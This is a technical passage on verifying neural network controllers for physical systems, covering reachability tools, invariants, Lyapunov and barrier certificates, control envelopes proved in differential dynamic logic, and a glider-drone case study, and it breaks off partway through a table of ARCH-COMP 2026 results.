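A tool can also compensate for lost dependence by splitting the starting set, as in the earlier example of splitting a network's inputs. On a piece [a, b] to the right of zero, separate intervals give x' ≤ b − 0.5a. If all pieces have width w, the rightmost one gives the largest bound, 0.5 + 0.5w. With w = 0.2 this is 0.6, so ten pieces prove |x'| ≤ 0.6. If the tool splits the new set into pieces of the same width in every period, the bound no longer explodes. It falls to 0.4, then 0.3, and approaches the piece width, 0.2, but never gets below it.

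Cutting each of six variables into ten parts gives a million pieces. Tools that retain more of the dependence need far fewer. The starting set of the quadrotor benchmark has six uncertain variables, and CROWN-Reach covers it with 1,024 pieces by cutting each of the three position variables into eight parts and one of the velocities into two. For TORA's ReLU controller, JuliaReach uses 240 pieces and CROWN-Reach uses 12. The number of pieces also depends on how the controller was trained. In the obstacle-avoiding robot benchmark, CROWN-Reach needs 640 pieces for a conventionally trained network and 25 for one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

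Another option is to split the whole state space into cells in advance. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, did this for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley. For each cell, they used a network verifier to find every action the controller might choose there, then calculated which cells the car could enter next. They proved that the car reaches the top from any starting position and speed.

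This took 341,523 cells for just two state variables. At the same resolution, six variables would need about 4 × 10^16. The cells had to be small to avoid false loops, which also appear with the cart. From the cell [0.2, 0.4], separate intervals put the next position in [0, 0.3]. This overlaps the original cell, so the cart appears able to stay there forever, although it has always left after two periods. Splitting the cell into quarters removes the loop.

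Julian and Kochenderfer also tried estimating the possible actions from 100 random states per cell. The sampling missed one action in one cell, which is enough to invalidate the proof. ReluVal, an interval-based verifier, found all the actions in 73 seconds, while Reluplex took about 16 hours.

### Six closed-loop tools

| Tool | Network | Plant | Activation functions | Command between readings |
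|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | held |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | held |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds | Taylor models | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and others | held |
| immrax | linear bounds | intervals or polytopes | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | updated continuously |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | Taylor models | any continuous function | held |
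| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | Taylor models | sigmoid, tanh | held |

In every period, JuliaReach has to convert between Taylor models, which it uses for the plant, and zonotopes, which it passes to the network. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that enclosing a Taylor model in a zonotope loses dependencies.

CROWN-Reach uses bounds from the CROWN family and Flow*, the same two components as the combination that proved nothing in the POLAR-Express comparison. Unlike that combination, it passes on the command as linear functions of the state and combines them symbolically with the plant's Taylor models, which preserves the command's dependence on the state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) takes a similar approach, converting the bounds from CROWN into Taylor models.

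immrax converts the closed loop into a larger system that describes how the bounds of the reachable set move. A single simulated trajectory of this larger system encloses all trajectories of the original one. This makes immrax fast, but it doesn't model the sample-and-hold, and on the single pendulum its verdict is the opposite of the other three tools' in the 2026 competition.

The original Verisig turned the network into differential equations, which is possible because the slope of a sigmoid can be calculated from its value, as σ(1 − σ). Each neuron becomes an extra state variable, so even a small controller produces a very large system. The method also excludes ReLU. Verisig 2.0 replaced this encoding with Taylor models. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) removed the restriction on activation functions by fitting one polynomial to the whole network. It bounds the polynomial's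 error by sampling, with a guarantee based on how fast the network's output can change. The number of samples grows quickly with the number of inputs, which is why later tools approximate each neuron separately.

The papers on CORA's method and on POLAR-Express each report that their own tool did best overall. For the CORA paper, Kochdumper and colleagues took their competitors' times from earlier publications, while Wang and colleagues ran every tool on one machine for the POLAR-Express paper. Wang and colleagues also found that some simulated runs of a quadrotor with 12 state variables left the reachable set that CORA had computed. A correct reachable set contains every run, so this pointed to a soundness error in the version of CORA they tested. Plotting simulations over the computed set is an easy way to check for such errors, though it can't rule them out.

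### Small starting sets

A proof often covers a much smaller starting set than an engineer would want. In the quadrotor benchmark, each of six variables starts between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach can't prove the property for this set, but it succeeds when the variables start between −0.004 and 0.004. Covering the full set would take 10^12 boxes of that size, and at roughly ten seconds per box, JuliaReach would need about 300,000 years.

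The competition's table lists CORA's result for CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, as "verified" with an asterisk. The result covers a starting set with 40 percent of the required width in each of four variables, which is 2.6 percent of the required volume.

### Fast controllers

Control engineers usually prefer a controller that updates its command more often. But more frequent updates mean a reachability tool must analyze more periods in the same amount of time, and it can lose information in each one. With separate intervals, the bound for the cart after five seconds is 58 if the controller acts every half second and 117 if it acts every tenth of a second.

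ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured this effect on the taxiing aircraft from the LinearizeNN benchmark. They divided the state space into 16,384 cells and calculated from how many of them the aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway:

| Commands per second | Share of cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
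| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

At 100 commands per second, the aircraft moves 5 centimetres between commands, while a cell is at least 15 centimetres wide. Rounding each result outward to whole cells can therefore add more distance than the aircraft travels between commands.

Their alternative treats the controller as updating continuously. It replaces the network with the linear models and error margins that LinearizeNN was designed to check, then follows the plant without interruption. This raised the share to 84 percent, but that result isn't proven, because α,β-CROWN and nnenum could not confirm or refute the error margins for about 80 percent of the cells and found counterexamples in a few others.

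The same difficulty affects CartPole, whose controller acts every 0.02 seconds and so issues 500 commands over the benchmark's 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on CartPole because of this high frequency.

### Switching between networks

VerticalCAS, a benchmark in which an aircraft must avoid another by climbing or descending, uses nine networks. The previous advice determines which network produces the next advice. If a reachable set contains states that lead to different advice, the tool must follow each possibility separately, and the number of sets can multiply at every step. CROWN-Reach instead checks at each step that all states in the set lead to the same advice. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for switching, so their developers wrote special programs for this benchmark.

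The pilot's choices add further possibilities. Most advice leaves three accelerations to choose from, which allows up to 59,049 sequences over ten steps. The property is supposed to hold for all of these sequences, but the tools model only a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration or one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. The second strategy may not be the worst case, because each choice also affects the advice that follows.

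### Curved safe sets and long horizons

On the unsolved spacecraft docking benchmark, simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set CORA computes grows extremely large. Wang and colleagues verified a version of the problem with POLAR-Express by making the distance-dependent speed limit an extra state variable. Their spacecraft starts much closer to its target and with a single fixed velocity, about 28 percent below the limit. In the competition's version, the starting speed can be as little as 2 percent below the limit.

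All these proofs cover only a fixed period. The property for TORA's ReLU controller covers 20 seconds, so proving it does not rule out a failure after that.

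## Can safety be proved for unlimited time?

Suppose a badly trained network pushes the cart gently in the wrong direction, with u = 0.02x, so that x' = 1.01x. From any start in [−0.5, 0.5], the cart stays within 0.6 of its target for 18 control periods, and a reachability tool could prove this. In the 19th period, a cart that started at 0.5 passes 0.6, and it keeps moving away from the target after that.

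Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that a cruise controller has to be safe however long the trip is, while closed-loop tools typically cover only seconds. Extending the horizon still leaves the time after it unproved. A proof for unlimited time needs an argument that holds at every step, which engineers can get from an invariant, a Lyapunov function, or a proof in differential dynamic logic.

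### Sets that the system cannot leave

An invariant is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. Write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the next state, with plant and controller combined. A set I proves safety for unlimited time if

- I contains every starting state;
- I contains no unsafe state;
- whenever x is in I, g(x) is in I too.

The system starts in I, so its next state is in I, and so is the one after that, without end.

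For the cart, let the starting set be [−1, 1] and let every position more than 1.2 from the target be unsafe. Take I = [−1, 1]. It contains the starting set and no unsafe position. If x is in I, then x' = 0.5x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which is inside I. The cart moves in a straight line from x to x', so it also stays in I between readings.

Only the third condition involves the network. The verifier searches for an x in [−1, 1] with |x + 0.5u| > 1 and returns "unsat", meaning none exists. The query contains only one copy of the network, but the result covers infinitely many steps. Linear bounds with slope α = 0 were too loose to prove |x'| ≤ 0.6, but they do prove |x'| ≤ 1, which is enough here.

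A reachability tool sometimes finds an invariant. If the reachable set at the end of some period lies inside the starting set, and the system was safe until then, the same argument proves it safe for all later periods. Over-approximation often makes the computed set too large to fit inside the starting set. For example, using separate intervals turns [−1, 1] into [−1.5, 1.5].

The set of all safe states is often not an invariant. A car that is one metre behind another and closing at 20 metres per second is still in a safe state, but it will crash. If the car can brake at a rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to lose a closing speed v, so an invariant has to exclude every state with a shorter gap. For a complicated plant, there may be no known formula like this, and finding the invariant becomes the hard part of the proof.

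A barrier certificate describes the invariant by a function h that is negative at every unsafe state and at least zero at every starting state. For a plant that moves continuously, Li and colleagues give the condition

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −γh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some γ > 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. From a positive starting value h_0, it can't drop below h_0·e^(−γt), so it never reaches zero. For the cart, take h(x) = 1 − x² and a controller that updates continuously, so that ẋ = −x. The left-hand side is (−2x)(−x) = 2x², which is never negative, so the condition holds for any γ.

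A control barrier function has to meet a weaker condition: in every state, at least one permitted command must satisfy the inequality. If the plant's equation is linear in the command, a verifier only has to try the corners of the set of permitted commands. Meeting the condition shows that a safe command always exists, but not that the network chooses it.

### Functions that always decrease

An invariant keeps the cart near its target but doesn't show that the cart ever gets there. For that, control engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it has to shrink at every step:

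V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

for some κ between 0 and 1. V then tends to zero, so the state tends to the target. For the cart, V(x) = |x| works with κ = 0.5, because V(x') = 0.5|x|. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a ReLU network can compute this V exactly.

Verifiers check the condition only on a bounded region, because they need a box of inputs to compute bounds and because the condition is usually false further out. For example, the plant ẋ = x + u drifts away from its target, and its motor may be limited to commands between −1 and 1. Beyond x = 1 the drift is stronger than the motor, so no controller can bring the system back. A system's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it settles at its target, and a Lyapunov proof identifies part of that region.

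Checking the decrease everywhere in a box is not sufficient, because the system might leave the box. Let V = x² + 4y² on the box where x and y both lie in [−1, 1]. A step from (0, 1) to (1.5, 0) lowers V from 4 to 2.25, but it ends outside the box, where nobody has checked anything. Li and colleagues therefore choose a threshold ρ and require, for every x in the box,

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) with g(x) in the box.

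A state in the box with V below ρ then moves to another such state with a lower V. These states form an invariant, and all of them lead to the target. With ρ = 1, the invariant in the example is an ellipse that fits inside the box. States with V ≥ ρ satisfy the requirement automatically, so bad behaviour in the corners of the box does not invalidate the proof.

The condition is hard to verify at the target because V and its change are both zero there, which leaves no margin. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic on a small piece [−w, w] around the cart's target. V(x') can be as large as 0.5w and V(x) as small as 0, so the upper bound on V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x) is 0.5w. This is positive for every w, so splitting the piece further never completes the proof. Users either allow a tiny tolerance, such as one millionth, or leave out a small region around the target.

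In continuous time, the condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x), and Li and colleagues check it only where V lies between two values c_1 and c_2. They also require the motion to point inward wherever this region touches the edge of the box. Together these conditions imply that every run starting with V ≤ c_2 reaches V ≤ c_1 in finite time and stays there. They don't imply that it settles exactly at the target.

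The continuous version is harder to check because the verifier has to bound the gradient of V, which is often a neural network. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) notes that network verifiers did not previously support this for many plants. The auto_LiRPA library now adds nodes to the network that compute the gradient, and bounds them like any other nodes. The continuous condition also assumes that the controller updates continuously, so a proof does not automatically apply to a controller that holds each command between updates.

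### Building the plant into the network

Verifying a discrete-time invariant or Lyapunov function requires checking a condition on one step from every state in a box. A network verifier can do this once the user adds the plant as extra layers, which turns the closed-loop property into an open-loop property of the enlarged network. For the Lyapunov condition, this network takes the state x, computes the command u = π(x) and the next state x' = f(x, u), and outputs V(x), x' and V(x') − (1 − κ)V(x).

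The cersyve benchmark works this way. Kaulen and colleagues describe its nine common control tasks, which include both linear and nonlinear plants. Each task has two versions of a trained safety certificate, one from after initial training and one from after fine-tuning. The input set is the whole bounded state space, which is unusual in a competition where many benchmarks allow only small changes to an image. Two output inequalities express that the certificate's safe set respects the task's constraints and that the system can't leave that set.

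LSNC-ReLU, the drone benchmark, tests Lyapunov stability for a system with six state variables. Each of its 80 queries covers a randomly chosen ring of states, c_1 < V(x) < c_2. A proof for one ring applies only to the states in that ring, so a full stability proof would need rings that cover the whole region without gaps.

The results that Ladner and colleagues published for 2026 differ sharply between the two benchmarks:

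| Tool | cersyve, 12 queries: proved / disproved | LSNC-ReLU, 80 queries: proved / disproved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 / 6 | 68 / 12 |
| vibecheck | 6 / 6 | 68 / 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 / 6 | no results |
| PyRAT | 5 / 6 | 0 / 8 |
| CORA | 5 / 6 | no results |
| NNV | 1 / 4 | 0 / 9 |

PyRAT and NNV found most of the drone's counterexamples but could not prove any of the rings. A year earlier, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with any results on LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark from its own team. The other tools have improved faster on cersyve, where PyRAT went from two proofs in 2025 to five in 2026.

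### When the plant is itself a trained network

Because LSNC-ReLU uses a trained imitation of the drone, the 68 proofs are about a drone that moves exactly as that network predicts.

How much they imply for the real drone depends on the size of the prediction error. Suppose the real next state is never further than ε from the predicted one, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. The proof for the model then gives, for the real plant,

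V(real next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + Lε.

This guarantees a decrease only while V(x) is above Lε/κ. Suppose the cart's real position after each period can differ from the predicted one by up to ε = 0.05. With V(x) = |x|, L = 1 and κ = 0.5, the guarantee holds only at distances above 0.1. The model cart keeps getting closer to its target, but the real one can stay 0.1 away forever if, in each period, it halves its distance to 0.05 and the error adds 0.05 back.

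An engineer who can bound the error can include it in the query as a disturbance w, an extra input to the network. Li and colleagues prove that the system then stays in the region where V is at most ρ if the disturbance adds at most ν to V in any step and ν/κ ≤ ρ. For the cart, ν is 0.05, so ρ must be at least 0.1, the same distance as before.

If the engineer knows the plant's equations, a verifier may be able to bound the trained model's error by comparing the model with those equations over the whole box of states. For a physical drone, the equations are also an approximation, and flight measurements reveal the error only at the measured states.

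The same caution applies to parts of cersyve. Its networks contain only linear layers, shortcut connections and ReLUs, so wherever a task's true equations contain a curve, the built-in plant model can only approximate them.

### Finding a certificate

A certificate must be found before the verifier can check it. Researchers now often train a neural network as the certificate, together with the controller. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a search finds states where the current certificate fails, and training continues with those states added to the data. Li and colleagues warn that this method often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify.

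They recommend certified training, which uses the verifier's own bounds. The training program cuts the state space into boxes and penalises the networks for every box in which the bounds fail to prove the condition. If the bounds on a box are too loose to be useful, the program splits the box. For the two-dimensional drone, this produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one from counterexample-guided synthesis.

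The main obstacle is still the number of state variables, which is at most six in the two competition benchmarks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 12 cersyve queries within a combined limit of about 18 minutes, and all 80 LSNC-ReLU queries within about 36 minutes. The networks are small, and those in cersyve have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tested its method on six plants with disturbances. The method runs branch and bound on a GPU, using bounds on the second and third derivatives of the certificate network, and it was much faster than methods that bound only the function's values or run on ordinary processors. Derivatives help because they make the bounds tighten faster as branch and bound divides the state space into smaller boxes. For example, if a bound's error equals the width of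 the box, an accuracy of 0.01 requires boxes 0.01 wide, and covering six variables that each range from 0 to 1 takes 10^12 of them. If the error equals the square of the width, boxes 0.1 wide are enough, and only 10^6 are needed. The amount of computation still grows rapidly with each added variable, and the paper leaves very high-dimensional plants as an open problem.

Similar work exists for barrier certificates. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the bounding methods of network verifiers to them. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reports its clearest gains in high-dimensional systems.

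### Proving an envelope and checking the network against it

Differential dynamic logic allows proofs about the plant that do not involve the network. It is a logic for programs that mix commands with differential equations. The formula [a]P means that P holds after every possible run of the program a. A program can contain a loop that repeats any number of times, so a proof about such a program covers unlimited time. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can handle differential equations even when nobody can write down their solutions.

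The proof concerns a control envelope, a rule that determines which commands are allowed in each state. For the cart, the envelope could allow any u with |x + 0.5u| ≤ 1. A cart that starts in [−1, 1] then stays there forever, whichever allowed command the controller picks. The remaining step is to check that the network outputs only allowed commands. Daggitt and colleagues divided the proof about the car in a crosswind in the same way.

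Teuber and colleagues turned this into a general method, VerSAILLE, which they illustrate with a cruise controller. The car in front drives at a constant speed, and the controller behind it acts at least every T seconds. The envelope always allows full braking, and allows other accelerations only if the gap and the speed permit them. The method has three steps:

1. Prove in KeYmaera X that any controller that keeps to the envelope avoids a collision. The proof uses an invariant, as before. Engineers can also take a proven envelope from the literature.
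2. Use an existing tool, ModelPlex, to turn the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new command.
3. Ask a network verifier for a state in the invariant where the network's command violates the formula.

If the answer in step 3 is "unsat", the safety proof carries over to the car with the network. The network query contains no differential equation. After retraining the network, an engineer has to repeat only the last step.

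These formulas are rarely linear. Braking distance, for example, depends on the square of the speed, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic. It encloses each curved condition between straight pieces and divides the input space into regions, each of which gives an ordinary linear query. The verifier nnenum then searches for violations, some of which are false alarms caused by the straight pieces. Around any violation there is a region where each neuron stays either on or off, so the network is linear there. To rule out false alarms, Mosaic replaces the network with that linear formula and has an SMT solver check the original curved condition. The solver's problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs, which keeps it manageable. For ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, the combined method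 is sound and complete.

Their largest case is VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance system from the closed-loop competition, with 270 ReLUs in each network. They used an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe, and assumed that the other aircraft flies level. They checked eight of the nine networks, leaving out the one used after a "clear of conflict" advisory. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes on a laptop processor. The other six are unsafe. In one example, the network reverses a climb into a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. Listing every unsafe region, up to 49,428 in one network, took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network, but the first counterexample was always found within an hour and a half.

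The cruise control networks took between 47 and 300 seconds. In a third case, a network steered an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

The two VerticalCAS proofs do not cover the advice "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples for both networks when the other aircraft climbs or descends. The implementation accepts only ReLU networks. It handled 270 neurons, while earlier unlimited-time methods had not got past 30 in similar settings, according to Teuber and colleagues. They say further case studies are limited by how few available network controllers are safe for unlimited time.

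The envelope also depends on a model of the plant. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car on a single highway lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. They compared their model with the simulator used to train the network and found that the simulator did not match the written specification. After trying to repair the mismatches, they still found numerous counterexamples, which pointed to faults in the training environment.

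## What is lost when a real controller is fitted to the tools?

Competition benchmarks come in a form that at least some tools accept. An engineer with a new controller first has to adapt the problem to fit a tool, and each change can alter what is proved. Kessler and colleagues describe the changes they made for their gliding drone in enough detail to show which ones mattered.

### A drone shaped like a seed

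The drone, which imitates the winged seed of *Alsomitra macrocarpa* (the Javan cucumber), is 7 centimetres long, weighs about 0.3 grams and has no engine. Swarms of such gliders could measure weather or pollution. The controller pitches the drone up or down by shifting its centre of mass.

The state has six variables:

- x_1 and x_2, the velocities along the wing and at right angles to it;
- x_3 and x_4, the pitch rate and the pitch angle;
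- x_5 and x_6, the horizontal and vertical position.

Three of the plant's equations are short:

ẋ_4 = x_3, ẋ_5 = x_1 cos x_4 − x_2 sin x_4, ẋ_6 = x_1 sin x_4 + x_2 cos x_4.

The other three describe lift, drag and the forces that turn the wing. These forces depend on the angle at which the air meets the wing, and they behave differently when the wing stalls, at around 14 degrees. Kessler and colleagues say their equations have far more nonlinear terms than any plant in the closed-loop competition.

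The network is tiny by comparison, with hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 ReLUs and 77 weights and biases in total. Every half second it reads all six state variables and outputs a position for the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193 on a scale where the drone's length is 1. It learned to imitate a conventional controller from 24 commands in each of nine simulated flights.

### The property they wanted

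The drone should follow the line x_6 = −x_5, which drops one metre for every metre forward. The sum x_5 + x_6 is therefore the drone's height above the line, and the ideal property is

for every starting state and every t ≥ t*, |x_5(t) + x_6(t)| ≤ y*.

No drone could satisfy this as written, because for any t*, some starting positions are too far away for the drone to reach the line in time. A provable version therefore needs a bounded set of starting positions.

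Even then, neither tool can express the property, because Marabou doesn't accept differential equations and CORA has to stop at a fixed time. The result would extend to unlimited time if CORA's reachable set returned to an earlier one, but it can't, because x_5 keeps growing as the drone moves forward.

The network's design adds to the problem because it takes x_5 and x_6 as separate inputs, and its training flights covered only the first 42 metres. Beyond that distance, it receives positions unlike any in its training data. None of the plant's equations depends on position, so a network that took the height above the line instead would avoid this and leave a verification problem with five state variables.

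Kessler and colleagues replaced the ideal property with two weaker tasks, one for each tool.

### What Marabou proved

The first task was to show that the network never steers the drone away from the line. Kessler and colleagues wrote five properties in Vehicle, which generates the queries for Marabou. A command of at least 0.187, the middle of the range, pitches the drone down, and a command of at most 0.187 pitches it up. The first two properties are

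1. if x_5 + x_6 ≥ y*, then f(x) ≥ 0.187;
2. if x_5 + x_6 ≤ −y*, then f(x) ≤ 0.187.

The critical y* for each network is the smallest threshold at which Marabou could prove the property. A low value means the network steers correctly even when the drone is close to the line.

They compared the ordinary network with networks trained in three other ways. Adversarial training searches around each training example for the small input change that affects the command most, and penalises the network for it. The other two methods, DL2 and Gödel logic, came from a companion project. Both turn a logical property into a numerical penalty, so each property had its own network.

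| Property | Ordinary | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: above the line, pitch down | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 2: below the line, pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Kessler and colleagues call these thresholds too wide to be useful, and some are so wide that the proofs hold only because there are no inputs to check. The queries cover only inputs within the range of the training data. The companion paper, *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025), lists these ranges as 0.48 to 41.71 metres for x_5 and −41.68 to 4.20 metres for x_6. The sum x_5 + x_6 therefore always lies between −41.20 and 45.91. With y* = 46, no permitted input meets the condition in property 1, and with y* = 42 none meets the condition in property 2. Marabou therefore established nothing about the ordinary network's steering in property 1 or any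 network's steering in property 2.

The value of 30 is a real guarantee, but it applies to a part of the input space far from the training flights, none of which went higher than 4.2 metres. To end up 30 metres above the line within the permitted range, a drone would have to descend less than 0.4 metres for each metre forward, while the line drops one metre.

The properties themselves may be partly responsible. Property 4 requires a pitch-up command when the drone is at most y* above the line but already moving fast and pitching down quickly. Every network passed this for every y*. But property 1 also applies when the drone is already pitching down. A network that satisfies property 4 up to 10 metres above the line must therefore output exactly 0.187 wherever the two conditions overlap if it is also to satisfy property 1 at y* = 5.

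Property 3 requires a moderate command, between 0.184 and 0.19, when the drone is near the line and points down at 43 to 45 degrees. It failed for every network and every y*. The property places no limit on the pitch rate, so it forbids a strong correction even when the drone is turning quickly away from that angle.

A better result for properties 1 and 2 still wouldn't prove that the drone stays near the line. For example, the controller u = −5x would always push the cart from earlier towards its target, but it would hold each command for half a second, so x' = x − 2.5x = −1.5x and the cart would overshoot further every time. Someone would have to prove separately that a drone with correct pitch commands returns to its line, and Kessler and colleagues did not attempt this.

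### Small changes in the input

Property 5 limits how much the command may change when every input changes by at most ε. The inputs are scaled from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.01 means one percent of each input's range. The parameter L* sets this limit, and a smaller L* is stricter. The table gives the percentage of training points at which Marabou proved the property, first for the ordinary network and then for the adversarially trained one.

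| ε | L* = 0.00001 | L* = 0.0001 | L* = 0.001 | L* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 0.0001 | 96.1 / 99.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 0.001 | 17.0 / 23.9 | 98.5 / 99.7 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 0.01 | timeout / 0 | timeout / 13.6 | timeout / 92.5 | 100 / 100 |

Where both networks have results, adversarial training gains at most seven percentage points. "Timeout" means Marabou ran out of time before verifying 100 points. The table therefore allows almost no comparison for the largest input changes, which are the most relevant to a noisy sensor.

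The timeouts are surprising for a network of this size. The training point in each query is fixed, so only the 11 ReLUs that process the changed input are undecided. They have at most 2,048 on-off patterns, which a solver could in principle check one by one.

### What CORA proved

The second task included the plant. The drone had to be within 2 metres of the line after 20 seconds, which is 40 control periods. It started level, at x_5 = 0, with a forward speed of exactly 1 metre per second and no other motion. Only its starting height could vary, from 1.43 to 4.29 metres.

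For the adversarially trained network, CORA's reachable set ended up inside the goal region, so the property holds for the modelled drone. For the ordinary network, part of the set ended up outside. Kessler and colleagues describe this as a failure, but the set is an over-approximation and may include states the modelled drone can't reach. The correct verdict is "unknown" unless a simulated flight misses the goal.

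The successful proof does not cover a launch at 1.01 metres per second, or one with the nose slightly down. When Kessler and colleagues let more than one starting variable vary, the reachable set grew uncontrollably. Some runs took more than eight hours even when only the starting height varied.

The Marabou proofs also don't cover the state in which CORA's drone launches. The drone starts with a pitch angle of zero, but the training data, and therefore Marabou's queries, contain only angles of −0.07 radians or steeper.

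### Which workarounds changed the proof

Some of the workarounds only made the computation longer or more awkward. Others replaced the question with a different one.

| Workaround | Why it was necessary | Effect on the meaning of the proof | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the network in one file | Marabou did not support comparing two runs | none, if the copies are identical | larger query |
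| Fixed limit on the command's change, near training points only | the query could not include the distance between the inputs | weaker property | easier query |
| Extra layers for normalisation | CORA does not rescale inputs | none, if the scaling is correct | slightly larger network |
| Simplified aerodynamics | the full equations were too complex for CORA | proof about a different plant | made the analysis possible |
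| Starting heights split into smaller intervals | the reachable set exploded | none | more runs |
| Time steps of 0.01 seconds | the reachable set exploded | none | longer runs |
| Five starting variables fixed | the reachable set exploded | far fewer starting states | made the analysis possible |

Normalisation is necessary because the inputs have such different ranges that adversarial training would otherwise disturb some far more than others. A change of 0.01 is more than 1 percent of the pitch angle's range but only about 0.02 percent of the horizontal position's. Kessler and colleagues trained on rescaled data and then built the conversion into the network's first and last layers. The conversion is exact arithmetic, so it doesn't change the controller, but an error in it would mean that CORA analysed a different controller.

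The aerodynamic simplification does change the plant. CORA works with first and second derivatives of the equations, and for the full model these had more terms than MATLAB could handle. Kessler and colleagues restricted the pitch angle and left out the effect of the drone's rotation on the angle at which the air meets the wing:

tan α = (x_2 − x_3y_1ℓ)/x_1 became tan α ≈ x_2/x_1,

where y_1 is the command and ℓ the drone's length. Within the ranges in the training data, the missing term changes α by no more than about 0.3 degrees. That is small, and an engineer could add it to the model as a bounded disturbance. Since the analysis didn't include such a disturbance, the proof applies only to the simplified drone. The original model is also two-dimensional and has no turbulence, although the wind is supposed to carry these drones.

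### Is the retrained network a better controller?

Kessler and colleagues caution that the two networks in the CORA result, besides being trained differently, may differ in how well they imitate the original controller. The result therefore doesn't establish that adversarial training made the drone safer. They suggest that future comparisons use networks with equal accuracy on test data.

Experiments by Flinkow and colleagues suggest that this difference can be large. They trained bigger networks for the same drone, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. The ordinary network's typical error was 0.00036, or 3 percent of the command's range. Training for one version of property 1 raised the error to between 0.00066 and 0.00069. Training for a limit on how sharply the command can change raised it to as much as 0.0022, or 18 percent of the range.

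Alternatively, both networks may fly about equally well, but CORA may compute tighter sets for the smoother one. Simulations could help distinguish these explanations. Only the starting height varies, so a few hundred simulated flights would cover the starting set densely and show whether the ordinary network ever misses the goal. Training several networks with each method would also help, since the adversarial results come from a single network.

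### A later proof for a different system

Daggitt and colleagues, including Ekaterina Komendantskaya from the drone study, cite that study as evidence that reachability tools slow down sharply as systems become more complex or time horizons grow. They used the same approach as for the car in a crosswind, combining a network query with a proof about the plant rather than extending the horizon. Their new example is a device that gives repeated doses of an antibiotic. The drug's concentration in the blood must never exceed a limit C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

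The network reads the current concentration C and four facts about the patient, then chooses a dose. Marabou checks that

C + (peak concentration from the new dose alone) ≤ C_safe.

The rest of the argument is a proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq. The device waits long enough between doses for each one to pass its peak. From then on, the contribution of every earlier dose can only fall, so the total never exceeds the sum that Marabou checked. The same reasoning applies to every later dose, so the proof covers unlimited time, including every moment between doses. The network query contains no differential equation.

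The argument relies on a formula for how each dose rises and decays. The drone's equations have no such formula, and its height above the line can rise or fall between commands. The same approach would work for the drone only if a property of the network guaranteed that the drone stays near its line, and the pitch commands in properties 1 and 2 don't guarantee this.

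## How do the tools compare in time and verdict on the same problems?

Kessler and colleagues tried only one reachability tool on their drone, so their results don't show whether another would have worked better. The two annual competitions allow such comparisons because they test several tools on the same problems. ARCH-COMP problems involve the closed loop, while most VNN-COMP problems involve only the network.

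### Closed-loop results in 2026

In ARCH-COMP 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach ran on the same server, which had a 64-core processor. The 12 benchmarks contain 23 problems, because some have several controllers or starting conditions. The table gives Sasaki and colleagues' published verdicts and times in seconds for 15 of these problems. It leaves out the other eight, which are versions of the collision avoidance benchmark VerticalCAS. A dash means no published result.

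| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (no sample-and-hold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 | verified, 0.1 |
| Unicycle-like car | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | verified, 7.1 | – |
| TORA, ReLU | verified, 9.0 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 66 | – |
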